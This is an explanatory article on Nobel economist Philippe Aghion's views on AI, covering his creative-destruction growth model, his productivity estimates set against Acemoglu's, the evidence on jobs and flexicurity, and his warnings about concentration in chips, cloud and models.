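# Philippe Aghion on AI since his 2025 Nobel Prize

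## Aghion's theory of growth and the occasions on which he has spoken about AI

Philippe Aghion (born in Paris on 17 August 1956) is a French economist who explains long-run growth by creative destruction, the process by which new technologies and firms displace old ones. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for that theory. Since then he has told audiences from London to Shanghai that AI can raise growth and create jobs, that a few dominant firms could stifle those gains, and that Europe must change its institutions to share in them. Much of this reasoning goes back to a model he and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt published in 1992.

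### Career and politics

Aghion's parents were Jewish immigrants from Egypt. His mother founded the fashion house Chloé, and his father was an art dealer and a communist. In the Nobel Prize podcast *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, Aghion says he chose economics because he was good at mathematics and "politically motivated", and because he wanted to know how politicians could reason so logically towards opposite conclusions. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 1987 and became an assistant professor at MIT. Howitt was visiting MIT that year, and the two built their model together.

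Aghion taught at Harvard from 2000 to 2015, according to Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How Growth Happens*. He is now a professor at the business school INSEAD and at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose lectures are open to anyone, and a visiting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He sat on the Conseil d'analyse économique (CAE), the council of economists that advises the French government, from 2006 to 2012 and became an honorary member in November 2026, according to the council's *Philippe Aghion, prix Nobel, devient membre d'honneur du CAE*.

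The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the prize on 13 October 2025. Half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr for work on the conditions that let technological progress sustain growth. Aghion and Howitt each received a quarter "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Nobel Prize fact page, *Philippe Aghion*, 2025).

Before winning the prize, Aghion had co-chaired a national AI commission that reported to President Emmanuel Macron in 2024, as the Associated Press's *Nobel Economics Prize Goes to 3 Researchers Explaining Innovation-Driven Growth* (2025) noted on the day of the award. In Le Monde's *Comment éviter le pire avec l'IA?* (2026), he recalls wondering how he could do the job when he knew nothing about AI. He relied on specialists such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and contributed the economics himself. He now warns that faster growth from AI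 depends on how quickly competition policy, education and investment adapt, a warning that INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* traces to the commission's report.

His connection with Macron is much older. They met in 2007, when Macron was a 29-year-old civil servant working on an economic report to which Aghion contributed. "I spoon-fed him," Aghion told the Financial Times in *Macron's legacy will be better than people think* (Johnston, 2025). Aghion later belonged to the circle of economists who met Macron at the Paris brasserie La Rotonde, pushed for the turn to supply-side policy in 2014 and contributed to Macron's 2017 presidential programme. Aghion stresses that he has never been an official adviser, and he says that Macron stopped listening to him during the fight over pension reform. Still, an Élysée official credited him with the "economic matrix for Macronism".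 He therefore gives his advice on AI and Europe as a participant in French economic policy.

### The 1992 model

Aghion, in *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, the Nobel lecture he gave at Stockholm University on 8 December 2025, reduces the model to a few lines. An economy makes its final output Y from an intermediate good, which one can picture as a machine:

Y = A·y^α, with α between 0 and 1

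Here y is the quantity of the intermediate good and A is its quality. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so adding machines cannot sustain growth, which has to come from A. Each innovation is a better version of the machine and multiplies A by a factor γ greater than 1. The innovator takes the market from the maker of the old version.

Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λz a year. The z stands for the amount of research that people undertake, and λ for how productive that research is. Over T years the economy can expect about λzT innovations, each of which multiplies output by γ. Average growth is therefore

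g = λz·ln γ

The natural logarithm converts a series of jumps into a steady yearly rate. If one innovation arrives every ten years (λz = 0.1) and each raises productivity by a fifth (γ = 1.2), the economy grows by about 1.8% a year, since ln 1.2 is about 0.18. If the arrival rate rises by half, to 0.15, growth rises to about 2.7%. After fifty years, output would be two and a half times its starting level at the lower rate and almost four times at the higher one. With one innovation a decade, growth would also reach 2.7% if each innovation raised productivity by about 31% instead of 20% (γ = 1.31).

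Aghion adds "Europe versus US!" to the slide concluding that growth rises with turnover and with the quality of innovations. AI enters the equation through λ. A technology that makes research easier raises the rate at which innovations arrive, and growth stays higher for as long as research stays easier. However, the equation cannot be used to forecast growth because nobody observes λ directly. Aghion's published figures for AI's effect on growth start instead from a count of the tasks that AI can automate.

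### Rents that motivate and rents that block

The model determines the amount of research, z. Entrepreneurs do research because they expect innovation rents, the extra profits an innovator earns until a rival overtakes it. Aghion's example is the smartphone, which displaced the landline, the older mobile phone, the camera and the CD player. He says its makers "were seeking rents, of course".

The present value of such a rent is π/(r + λz), where π is the annual profit, r is the interest rate and λz is the rate at which a rival may arrive at any time. At an interest rate of 5%, the rent is worth 6.7 years of profit with one innovation a decade. With the faster arrival rate above, it is worth only 5, because the next innovator tends to come sooner. The turnover that produces growth therefore also reduces the reward for innovating.

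Aghion puts a harsher conflict at the centre of the theory. Once an innovator becomes the incumbent, the firm already established in the market, it can use its rents to keep out new entrants. Suppose the incumbent in the example halves the arrival rate of innovations, to one every twenty years. Its position is now worth 10 years of profit instead of 6.7, so it would gain from spending up to three years' profit on lobbying, lawsuits or buying up challengers. Growth for everyone else falls from 1.8% to 0.9%. "Regulating a market economy is largely about how to manage this contradiction", he writes in his slides, and he applies the same idea to the large technology firms that came out of the IT revolution and now hold strong positions in AI.

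In the basic 1992 model, only outsiders innovate, and stiffer competition in the product market reduces the rent they hope to earn, so the model alone does not show that more competition is always good. The case for competition needs an extension, which Aghion covers next in the lecture, where innovation goes step by step and established firms can respond. Firms that are level with their rivals then innovate to escape the competition, while firms far behind may give up. The overall effect depends on how close the firms in a sector are to the technological frontier.

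### Three policies, and how flexicurity works

In the last part of the lecture, Aghion compares the United States, which he thinks does well on innovation and badly on social protection, with Europe, where he sees the reverse. By his figures, 17.8% of Americans live in poverty, compared with 5.8% of Danes. He argues that a country can have both innovation and social protection, and names three policies that he says would promote both: competition, education and flexicurity.

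Competition keeps the market open to entrants, and Aghion's slides also link innovation by entrants to social mobility. Education matters to him because of what economists call "lost Einsteins", people who could have become inventors but whose background prevented it. According to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026), he argued in his LSE lecture that higher-earning parents are better able to pass on the knowledge and inspiration to innovate.

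Flexicurity is the Danish system that makes hiring and dismissal easy and gives the unemployed high benefits, retraining and help finding work. The Danish labour-market agency, STAR, describes it in *Flexicurity* as a "golden triangle" of job mobility, income security and active labour-market policy. Aghion values it because firms can dismiss and hire staff as technologies change, and workers have less reason to resist the changes.

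In autumn 2025 he summed up the benefit as 90% of one's salary for two years. By the following spring, both in Le Monde and in conversation with the economist Simon Johnson (Aghion and Johnson (2026), in *Why Is Europe's Economy Falling Short?*), he was adding that the 90% holds only up to a certain income. In 2026 the benefit for someone with full-time insurance is capped at 22,041 kroner a month, which a worker reaches with a gross wage of 26,620 kroner, according to *Unemployment benefits*, a guide from the Danish trade union 3F. The 90% applies to pay after an 8% labour-market contribution. Someone who earned 50,000 kroner a month gets the same 22,041, only 44% of the old wage. Some claimants get a supplement in the first three months.

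The insurance is also voluntary. Under the official rules in Life in Denmark's *Unemployment benefits*, a worker must normally have paid into an unemployment fund for at least a year and have earned at least 286,632 kroner over the past three years. Benefits last for two years within a three-year period, and each hour worked extends them by two hours. Claimants must apply for jobs, log their applications and be ready to start work at a day's notice. People outside the funds can claim only a lower, means-tested benefit. Flexicurity replaces most of a low wage and perhaps half of a good one, which matters if AI displaces well-paid office workers.

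Aghion's main evidence that the system protects people is a study by his colleague Alexandra Roulet. She studied roughly 25,000 Danes who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed between 2001 and 2006, and compared them with similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. Using closures makes the comparison fairer because they affect healthy and unhealthy staff alike, whereas an employer choosing whom to dismiss may pick people who are already ill. She reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Unemployment Doesn't Have to Be So Damaging* that the two groups did not differ significantly in antidepressant purchases, serious illness needing hospital care or deaths. Household income after tax and benefits fell by only 6% in the first year.

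Earlier American research, which Roulet cites, found far worse effects. Among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession, mortality was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the following year and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. Roulet (2018) can rule out effects of about 2% on most health outcomes but only of about 15% on mortality, which excludes a jump in deaths like the immediate American one but not a rise as large as the long-run one.

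Other Danish research has found that job loss can harm health. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) used records on the whole Danish population from 1980 to 2006. It found that, among men with a firm footing in the labour market, losing a job in a plant closure raised overall mortality, deaths from circulatory disease and suicide. The study covers a longer period and a narrower group than Roulet's, which may explain part of the difference in results. Still, Aghion's statement that job loss in Denmark has "essentially no negative impact" on health is stronger than the Danish research as a whole supports.

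Two details of Roulet's study also make it harder to cite in support of today's system. The workers she studied could draw benefits for up to four years, twice the present limit. And their careers fared worse than their health. Five years on, they were twice as likely as the comparison group to have left the labour force, and their gross earnings were 12% lower.

### Where he has spoken about AI

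The Nobel lecture has almost nothing on AI. It appears only on the last slide before the thanks, where Aghion credits it with "considerable growth and employment creation potential" and adds that this again depends on appropriate policies. His views on the subject come from the interviews and talks around the lecture. Some were brief, like the closing part of a January 2026 lecture near Paris that Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Econ Nobel Prize Lecture* summarises. The main occasions were these:

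- October 2025: in a telephone interview just after the announcement, which the Nobel Prize published under the title *Philippe Aghion* (2025), he recommended flexicurity and easy entry for new firms without mentioning AI, and four days later he spoke at the Collège de France on the question *Should we fear AI?* (2025).
- November 2025: over lunch with the Financial Times he told Johnston that AI made him optimistic because it automates part of the production of ideas, meaning research and invention, and that weak competition made him less so.
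- December 2025: in Stockholm he took a question on the greatest possibilities and risks of AI in a filmed interview on the 6th, and gave the Nobel lecture on the 8th.
- February 2026: at the LSE he said, "We have a competition problem in AI".
- April 2026: in Le Monde he debated jobs, taxes and schools with Charles Ferguson, a Silicon Valley investor and documentary maker, and both men dismissed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI research.
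- June 2026: in an interview for Project Syndicate he discussed Europe's lag with Johnson, himself a Nobel laureate, and explained why he expects more from AI than their colleague Daron Acemoglu does.
- September 2026: in a video speech to a Shanghai conference, which Caixin Global's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026) reports, he put the gain at more than one percentage point of productivity growth a year and warned that market concentration could blunt it.
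- September 2026: he joined in proposing a European AI strategy.
- November 2026: in Brussels he urged Europe to accept the job losses and the new jobs together, the message of Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

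## How much growth and how many jobs he expects from AI

Aghion usually says that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. That would more than double France's underlying productivity growth, which is about 0.5% a year. He and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, calculated the figure in *AI and Growth* (2024). They used a formula from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who had used it to predict a gain about a tenth as large.

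### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by the weight of those tasks in the economy times the average saving on each. In practice this means multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = E × P × S × L

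E is the share of tasks exposed to AI, and P is the share of those where AI is worth its cost. S is the labour cost that AI saves on a task, and L is labour's share of income. L matters because if labour makes up about half of a firm's costs, saving 27% on labour cuts its total costs by only about 14%.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Aghion and Bunel, baseline | Aghion and Bunel, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
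| Tasks exposed to AI (E) | 20% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share worth automating (P) | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved (S) | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of income (L) | 53.5% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 0.65% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Extra growth a year, in points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Acemoglu's first two numbers imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years (0.20 × 0.23). The last two give a cost saving of 14.4% on that part, and multiplying the two percentages gives 0.66%. An earlier draft had 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and the 0.07 points a year that Aghion quotes comes from that figure. Aghion's own baseline is 6.8% (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57). Compounded over a decade, 0.07 points a year leaves productivity about 0.7% higher, and 0.68 points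 leaves it 7% higher.

The 0.68 that Aghion and Bunel call their median estimate comes from one scenario they chose. The range around it is wide enough to include Acemoglu's estimate.

"So the disagreement is empirical, not conceptual," Aghion said in his conversation with Simon Johnson. Exposure accounts for the largest part of it: Aghion's figure for E is three times Acemoglu's, while his P is 2.2 times and his S 1.5 times as large. Acemoglu starts from a study that had GPT-4 classify 19,265 work tasks, and he counts a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from an International Monetary Fund study that rates work by the abilities it requires. This looser test probably brings in work where AI helps only a little, yet the formula applies the full 40% saving to all of it, which seems too generous.

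Aghion has the better argument on the second factor. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at current costs, so keeping it fixed means assuming that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel let costs fall by 22% a year, the recent trend in the price of computing, which raises the share to about 50%. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips do not make programming or data cheaper. Even when he raises the share to 30%, he estimates a ten-year gain of only about 0.9%.

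Both papers base their estimates of the labour saved on the same three experiments. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task 55.8% faster, and professionals with ChatGPT wrote 40% faster. Customer-service agents handled 14% more queries in the first month and about 25% more after three months. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers, whose task suited the tool unusually well, and uses the 14% figure for customer service. Aghion and Bunel average all three experiments, using the 25% figure for customer service.

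Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments tested easy tasks. Hard tasks, such as decisions that depend heavily on context, have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. He classes 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and guesses that AI saves 7% of labour on the rest, which lowers the average saving from 27% to 21.6% and the ten-year gain to 0.53%. He also expects firms to need years to reorganise around AI.

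Acemoglu has continued this line of criticism. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects a debate from that October in which he grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspects that laboratories are building "distorted intelligence". However, his savings figures come from tools of the GPT-3 generation, and models have since become far more capable. This is a reason to expect higher inputs than his, but it does not show that Aghion's are correct.

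### Electricity, computing and other forecasts

Aghion's second method is based on earlier technological revolutions rather than on tasks. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, when electricity spread through industry. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, during the computing boom. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the computing boom, and 1.3 if it matched electricity.

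Aghion and Bunel also use electricity to explain why the gains take time. Early electric factories kept the layout of the water mill, with every machine lined up along one central shaft. Owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines only once each machine had its own small motor, in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so with a similar lag its effects would appear this decade.

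The comparison is circular because it shows only how much AI would add to growth if it were as important as electricity or computing. It also attributes the whole acceleration to one technology. When each boom ended, growth fell below its starting rate, to 1.4% in Europe after 1932 and 1.0% in the United States after 2007.

Other forecasts mostly fall between Acemoglu's and Aghion's, or a little above:

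- Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but widens the range of affected occupations and adds a timeline for adoption. The result is about 0.15 points a year, according to the survey *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).
- Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and arrive at up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year.
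- The OECD expects 0.2 to 0.4 points of labour productivity growth if adoption is slow and up to 1.3 if it is fast, in the large rich economies of the G7, as Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) reports.
- The economist Jonathan Haskel's central estimate, in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, is as much as 1 point of labour productivity growth for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe.

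The gap Haskel describes matters most for Aghion's audience. Aghion's baseline uses one exposure figure for all developed countries, so it cannot show whether Europe would gain less than America.

### The production of ideas

Aghion expects all these gains in growth from automating goods and services to be temporary. Once every firm that can use AI does so, growth returns to its old rate, though the economy stays richer than it would have been. He also expects AI to raise growth lastingly by making it easier to recombine old ideas into new ones. In the 1992 model, this is a rise in λ, the productivity of research. An extra 0.4 points of growth a year would leave productivity 22% higher after fifty years, compared with 7% from the baseline decade of automation.

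The 2024 paper gave no estimate of this effect. In June 2026 Aghion told Johnson that it could add at least 0.2 points a year, and that his team in Paris had not yet fully quantified it. By 10 September his estimate was at least 0.4. Zhao (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习*, reports that he added it to the 0.68 in his speech to the Shanghai conference, for a total of 1.08. At that rate, productivity would be about 11% higher after ten years.

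Neither Zhao nor Chen (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, names a study behind the higher number. Raising the 1.8% growth in the earlier worked example by 0.2 points would require innovations to arrive 11% more often, and raising it by 0.4 points would require them to arrive 22% more often. Without a published calculation, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

In the same speech he called 0.68 "only a lower bound", which is true only in the sense that the figure leaves out growth from new ideas. The paper's range starts at 0.07, and the estimate also ignores the damage that weak competition could do.

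*Cinco pasos urgentes para lograr que la IA genere empleo en Europa* (Aghion, 2025), an article based on a 2024 talk, cites a discredited study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT as evidence for the ideas effect. The study reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT said in May 2025, before the article came out, that it had no confidence in the study's data.

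Events in 2026 support the idea better. AI systems have proved long-open theorems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at AI labs. Acemoglu left science out of his estimate because he thought large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years, and that now looks like a mistake.

It is unclear how much this adds to growth. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to make and test a new material, a difficulty that Aghion and Bunel raise. Few theorems lead directly to a product. AI research affects the economy more directly, because better and cheaper models increase both the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share worth automating. Progress there would therefore also raise the 0.68 estimate.

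It is less certain whether the effect would be permanent. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast inventions like the light bulb, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has one, with inventions whose effects last longer. They call AI's effect on the innovation process "a crucial open question". If new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a better research tool will raise growth only temporarily.

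### Bottlenecks and the case for explosive growth

Some forecasters expect far more than Aghion does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published scenarios in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, according to *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a post from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. At 15.4% a year, output would more than quadruple in a decade. AI could produce such growth by improving itself, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next.

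*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, is a well-known reply to this argument. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones expand. Whatever is essential and hard to improve therefore limits growth.

Suppose AI did 60% of all work for free, and the economy needed the other 40% in fixed proportion. If everyone moved to the remaining work, output would rise to two and a half times its current level, but no further. For output to quadruple under the same assumptions, AI would have to do three-quarters of all work. The same limit applies to research. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials, it would still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly.

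The argument shows that partial automation cannot produce unlimited growth. It leaves open how much work resists automation and whether that work always will, and believers in explosive growth disagree on those points. The bottleneck is less of a problem for Aghion's more modest forecast, but it is a reason to doubt that faster discovery will quickly lead to faster growth.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how AI could slow growth. If some steps in research still need people, and AI lets rivals take over an innovator's market sooner, people may invest less in innovating. Aghion rarely brings this up in interviews, although it follows from his theory of innovation rents.

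The Bennett School post makes a different objection, that almost all studies of AI and growth estimate how much more the economy could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. This objection applies to Aghion as well as to Anthropic.

### Jobs

Aghion accepts that AI is already destroying jobs. He is still optimistic, arguing that a firm that adopts AI becomes more productive, can sell a cheaper or better product, wins more customers and so may need more staff. New ideas also lead to new products and firms. He expects demand to grow for plumbers, cooks, nurses, care workers and people who service robots.

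The evidence comes mainly from France. With Céline Antonin, Bunel and Xavier Jaravel, he compared similar French firms and found that the ones that automated created more jobs. He opposes a tax on robots for that reason. He says a follow-up in Denmark, which compares firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not, also suggests that adopters create more jobs.

A second French study looks at AI itself, using data on firms from 2018 to 2020. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel report that firms that adopted AI tended to increase both sales and total employment. Demand for labour rose even in occupations that others class as vulnerable, such as accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work. What firms used AI for mattered more than the occupation. AI for digital security was associated with job growth, while AI for administrative processes tended to have small negative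 effects. The article does not quantify these effects.

These findings support his forecast less than they first appear to. The adopters were already much larger and more productive than other firms, so some might have grown without AI. A firm can also grow by taking business from another. If an adopter goes from 100 employees to 110 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 85, the adopter has added 10 jobs but the two firms together have lost five. Aghion and his co-authors recognise this when they write that the main risk to workers comes from people at other firms using AI.

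The data also end two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether firms will use AI for office work they used to give to new graduates. A firm can also grow while hiring fewer beginners. In the customer-service experiment, the least experienced agents had the largest productivity gain, about 35%. That makes a beginner more useful to an employer, but it also lets fewer beginners do the same work.

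By contrast, more recent American figures show that employment in jobs that AI could do completely has fallen by 0.75% since 2021, and that growth in highly exposed occupations has slowed since 2022, according to the Penn Wharton findings in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*. The figures alone do not show that AI caused this small fall. Losses could be much larger if AI advances quickly. Anthropic's extreme scenario includes 12% unemployment, and 18% among workers in cognitive jobs.

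In April 2026 Aghion described repetitive and administrative tasks as the most exposed to AI (Mines Paris – PSL, *AI, a “runaway horse” to be tamed to transform the economy*, 2026). The evidence supports his claim that adopting AI need not shrink a firm, but it does not yet support a forecast that total employment will rise.

### The American backlash and the AI bubble

When Johnson mentioned the growing American backlash against AI, Aghion blamed the country's lack of "proper labor-market institutions". He argued that globalisation and the IT revolution had already hurt many Americans who were poorly prepared for them, and that politicians did not take the resulting "deaths of despair" seriously. Without safety nets, he said, another wave of job losses would feed populism. He thinks Denmark has contained populism through flexicurity. His explanation is plausible for people who fear losing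 their jobs, but he and Johnson cite no comparison of Danish and American attitudes to AI, and Americans may object to AI for reasons that unemployment benefits would not address.

He is relaxed about a financial bubble. In *Philippe Aghion*, an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara in June 2026, he described a bubble as a time when many projects appear and some then start to fail, and said that its bursting is "not a tragedy". He did not expect the AI bubble to burst soon, because he saw much more development ahead. He also pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis came from subprime debt, not from the internet bubble. By that reasoning, the danger depends on how much of the AI boom is financed by debt, and he added that "one must be careful with debt".

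## His warnings about concentrated markets, schools and other risks

Aghion warns most often that a few large firms will control AI and keep newcomers out. At a discussion among the three laureates in December 2025, he gave Google and Microsoft as examples and said that monopolised AI would become "a barrier to growth", according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE*. A few weeks earlier, he had told Johnston that weak competition could "again stifle the growth potential of AI". The "again" refers to the IT revolution.

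### How the IT boom ended

In Aghion's account, information technology raised American productivity growth between 1996 and 2005, and "superstar" firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart expanded fast. According to Zhao's report on the Shanghai speech, industries became more concentrated, the entry rate of new firms began to fall around 2000, and productivity growth then dropped. The average mark-up, the margin of price over cost, also rose. INSEAD Knowledge attributes this to superstars, which already had high mark-ups, gaining market share, rather than to every firm becoming more profitable.

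Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart and colleagues modeled this sequence in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (2023). In the model, some firms are better run than others, which lowers their costs on everything they sell, and rivals cannot easily copy this advantage. Walmart's logistics would be an example. Overhead limits how far these firms expand, because it rises as they add product lines. IT makes it cheaper to manage many lines at once, so the well-run firms, which earn more on each line, expand into new ones. Growth rises for a while because they innovate to enter those lines and because efficient firms account for more of the economy's production.

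Growth later falls because the spread of superstars gives every firm less reason to innovate. Suppose an ordinary firm makes a product for €100 and a newcomer with the same costs invents a version that is 20% better. The old producer cannot cut its price below €100 without losing money, so the newcomer can charge €120 and earn a mark-up of 20%. If the old producer is a superstar with costs of €90, the newcomer can charge only €108 and earns 8%. When superstars hold a fifth of all product lines, a newcomer can expect an average mark-up of 17.6%. When they hold three-fifths, it can expect 12.8%, more than a quarter less. Superstars also earn less on each new line, because they increasingly compete with one another.

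In this model, superstars discourage innovation simply by being efficient, without breaking rules or buying rivals. In interviews, Aghion instead describes large technology firms buying potential challengers and regulators failing to stop them. Both may have happened, but they call for different policies. Stricter merger control would address the acquisitions but do little about a firm that grows because it is better run.

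Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates offer another explanation in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023). In their model each market has a leader and a follower, and the follower sometimes catches up by learning from the leader. If knowledge spreads more slowly, leaders stay ahead for longer and the gap widens. Leaders then feel less pressure to innovate, followers lose hope of catching up, and potential entrants stay away. They compare this with other possible causes, including changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of entry, and find that the slower spread of knowledge explains the most. Knowledge may be spreading more slowly because firms now depend more on data that their rivals do not have.

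The two accounts overlap on most of the facts but differ on mark-ups inside firms. In the first, each firm's mark-up falls, and the average rises only because superstar firms grow. In the second, leaders' mark-ups rise as they pull ahead. The pattern INSEAD Knowledge describes fits the first account better, but the second may be more relevant to AI, since the leading laboratories publish less about their methods than they did a decade ago.

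American business creation also began to decline earlier than Aghion's summary suggests. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues show in *Where has all the skewness gone?* (2016) that it was already falling in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly in retail and services. The IT boom cannot have caused that earlier decline. High-tech start-ups did become rarer after 2000, which supports him on the sector that matters most for the comparison with AI.

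### The AI value chain

Aghion applies the precedent to the AI value chain, the series of markets that runs from chips and cloud computing through data and models to applications. In Shanghai he said the early stages were already concentrated, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominating the cloud and very few firms selling graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on.

Market data support his warning about concentration. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Chips designed by Google and Amazon made up much of the rest, so two of the three cloud leaders are also Nvidia's main challengers.

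Concentration could spread to the later stages too. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, finds network effects and economies of scale at every level, including data and models. Market shares at one moment can miss how easily rivals could displace the leading firms, so Aoki proposes tracking several measures together, including entry, innovation, how easily customers can switch and who has access to essential inputs. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, worries that if one or a few companies ran most of the assistants that book restaurants or compare health insurance for their users, those companies would gain great power over what people buy.

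Competition authorities share at least part of Aghion's concern. On 4 December 2026, France's Autorité de la concurrence and economy ministry hosted a G7 summit in Paris on the key inputs into AI, according to the authority's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Remedies, with break-ups last

When Johnston asked whether America should break up its technology giants, Aghion replied, "I don't say break them up right away." He would first examine whether their mergers had deterred entry and innovation. If so, he would make the firms share data and consider breaking them up only if they refused.

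Competition authorities usually judge a merger by whether it will raise prices. That test works badly for a start-up that has few customers but might become important. Aghion wants authorities to consider how a deal would affect innovation instead. Even an innovation test would miss some AI deals unless mergers were defined broadly. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying the company.

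Data sharing reduces the advantage that Akcigit and Ates emphasise by letting followers learn from the data leaders have collected. But Aghion's own theory of innovation rents implies that a firm has less reason to gather and clean data if it expects to hand it over. He has not said which data he means. This disincentive would matter less for records of how people use a search engine, which are a by-product of running it, than for training examples that a laboratory may pay experts large sums to write.

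In his conversation with Johnson, Aghion also proposed applying the approach of the Digital Markets Act to every stage of AI production, from chips to applications. The act, an EU law, imposes duties on the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of its rivals, for instance, and must let users take their data elsewhere. These duties apply in advance, so the European Commission does not first have to prove that a firm has harmed competition. The services the act lists already include cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not chips or AI models as such. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers.

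Aghion gave Johnson no list of new duties, but the act's existing duties suggest some. A cloud provider might have to let customers move their work to a rival cheaply and offer competing models on the same terms as its own. A chipmaker might have to let software written for its chips run on others. Aghion's commission also proposed support for open-source models and access to training data, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The act has a last resort much like his. If a gatekeeper systematically breaks the rules, the European Commission can ban it from making certain acquisitions or order it to sell parts of its business.

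Charles Ferguson, the investor who debated Aghion in Le Monde, doubts that any of this will work. He said antitrust cases are slow and ineffective in both America and Europe, and sometimes hit the wrong companies. He thinks start-ups partly protect America from monopoly because they keep producing new competitors, and that even Google now faces a threat from newer AI models. Aghion agreed about the start-ups and turned to Europe's lack of venture capital.

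### Newcomers that depend on the incumbents

Ferguson's example is the best evidence against the warning. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both make models that match or beat Google's. Chinese developers add pressure on prices. Caixin, which covered the Shanghai speech in *2025年诺奖得主阿吉翁：警惕市场竞争不足阻碍AI创新* (2026), also reported on the day of the speech that the Chinese company DeepSeek had replaced one of its models and cut its prices. This looks more like creative destruction than the stagnation Aghion fears.

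*Deciphering the Meaning of This Year's Nobel Prize in Economics*, an article in The Sling, quotes Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, who argues that under Aghion and Howitt's theory the number of firms matters less than whether new innovators can challenge established ones. The article responds that courts do not simply count firms, and that Aghion himself has called for competition policy in AI. It also describes how a company that dominates search could block challengers without any merger, by answering queries with its own AI tool so that better tools from rivals never reach the public.

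Albrecht's test is a good one, and AI models currently pass it. But the newcomers buy most of their computing power from the incumbents, which have also supplied much of their capital. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

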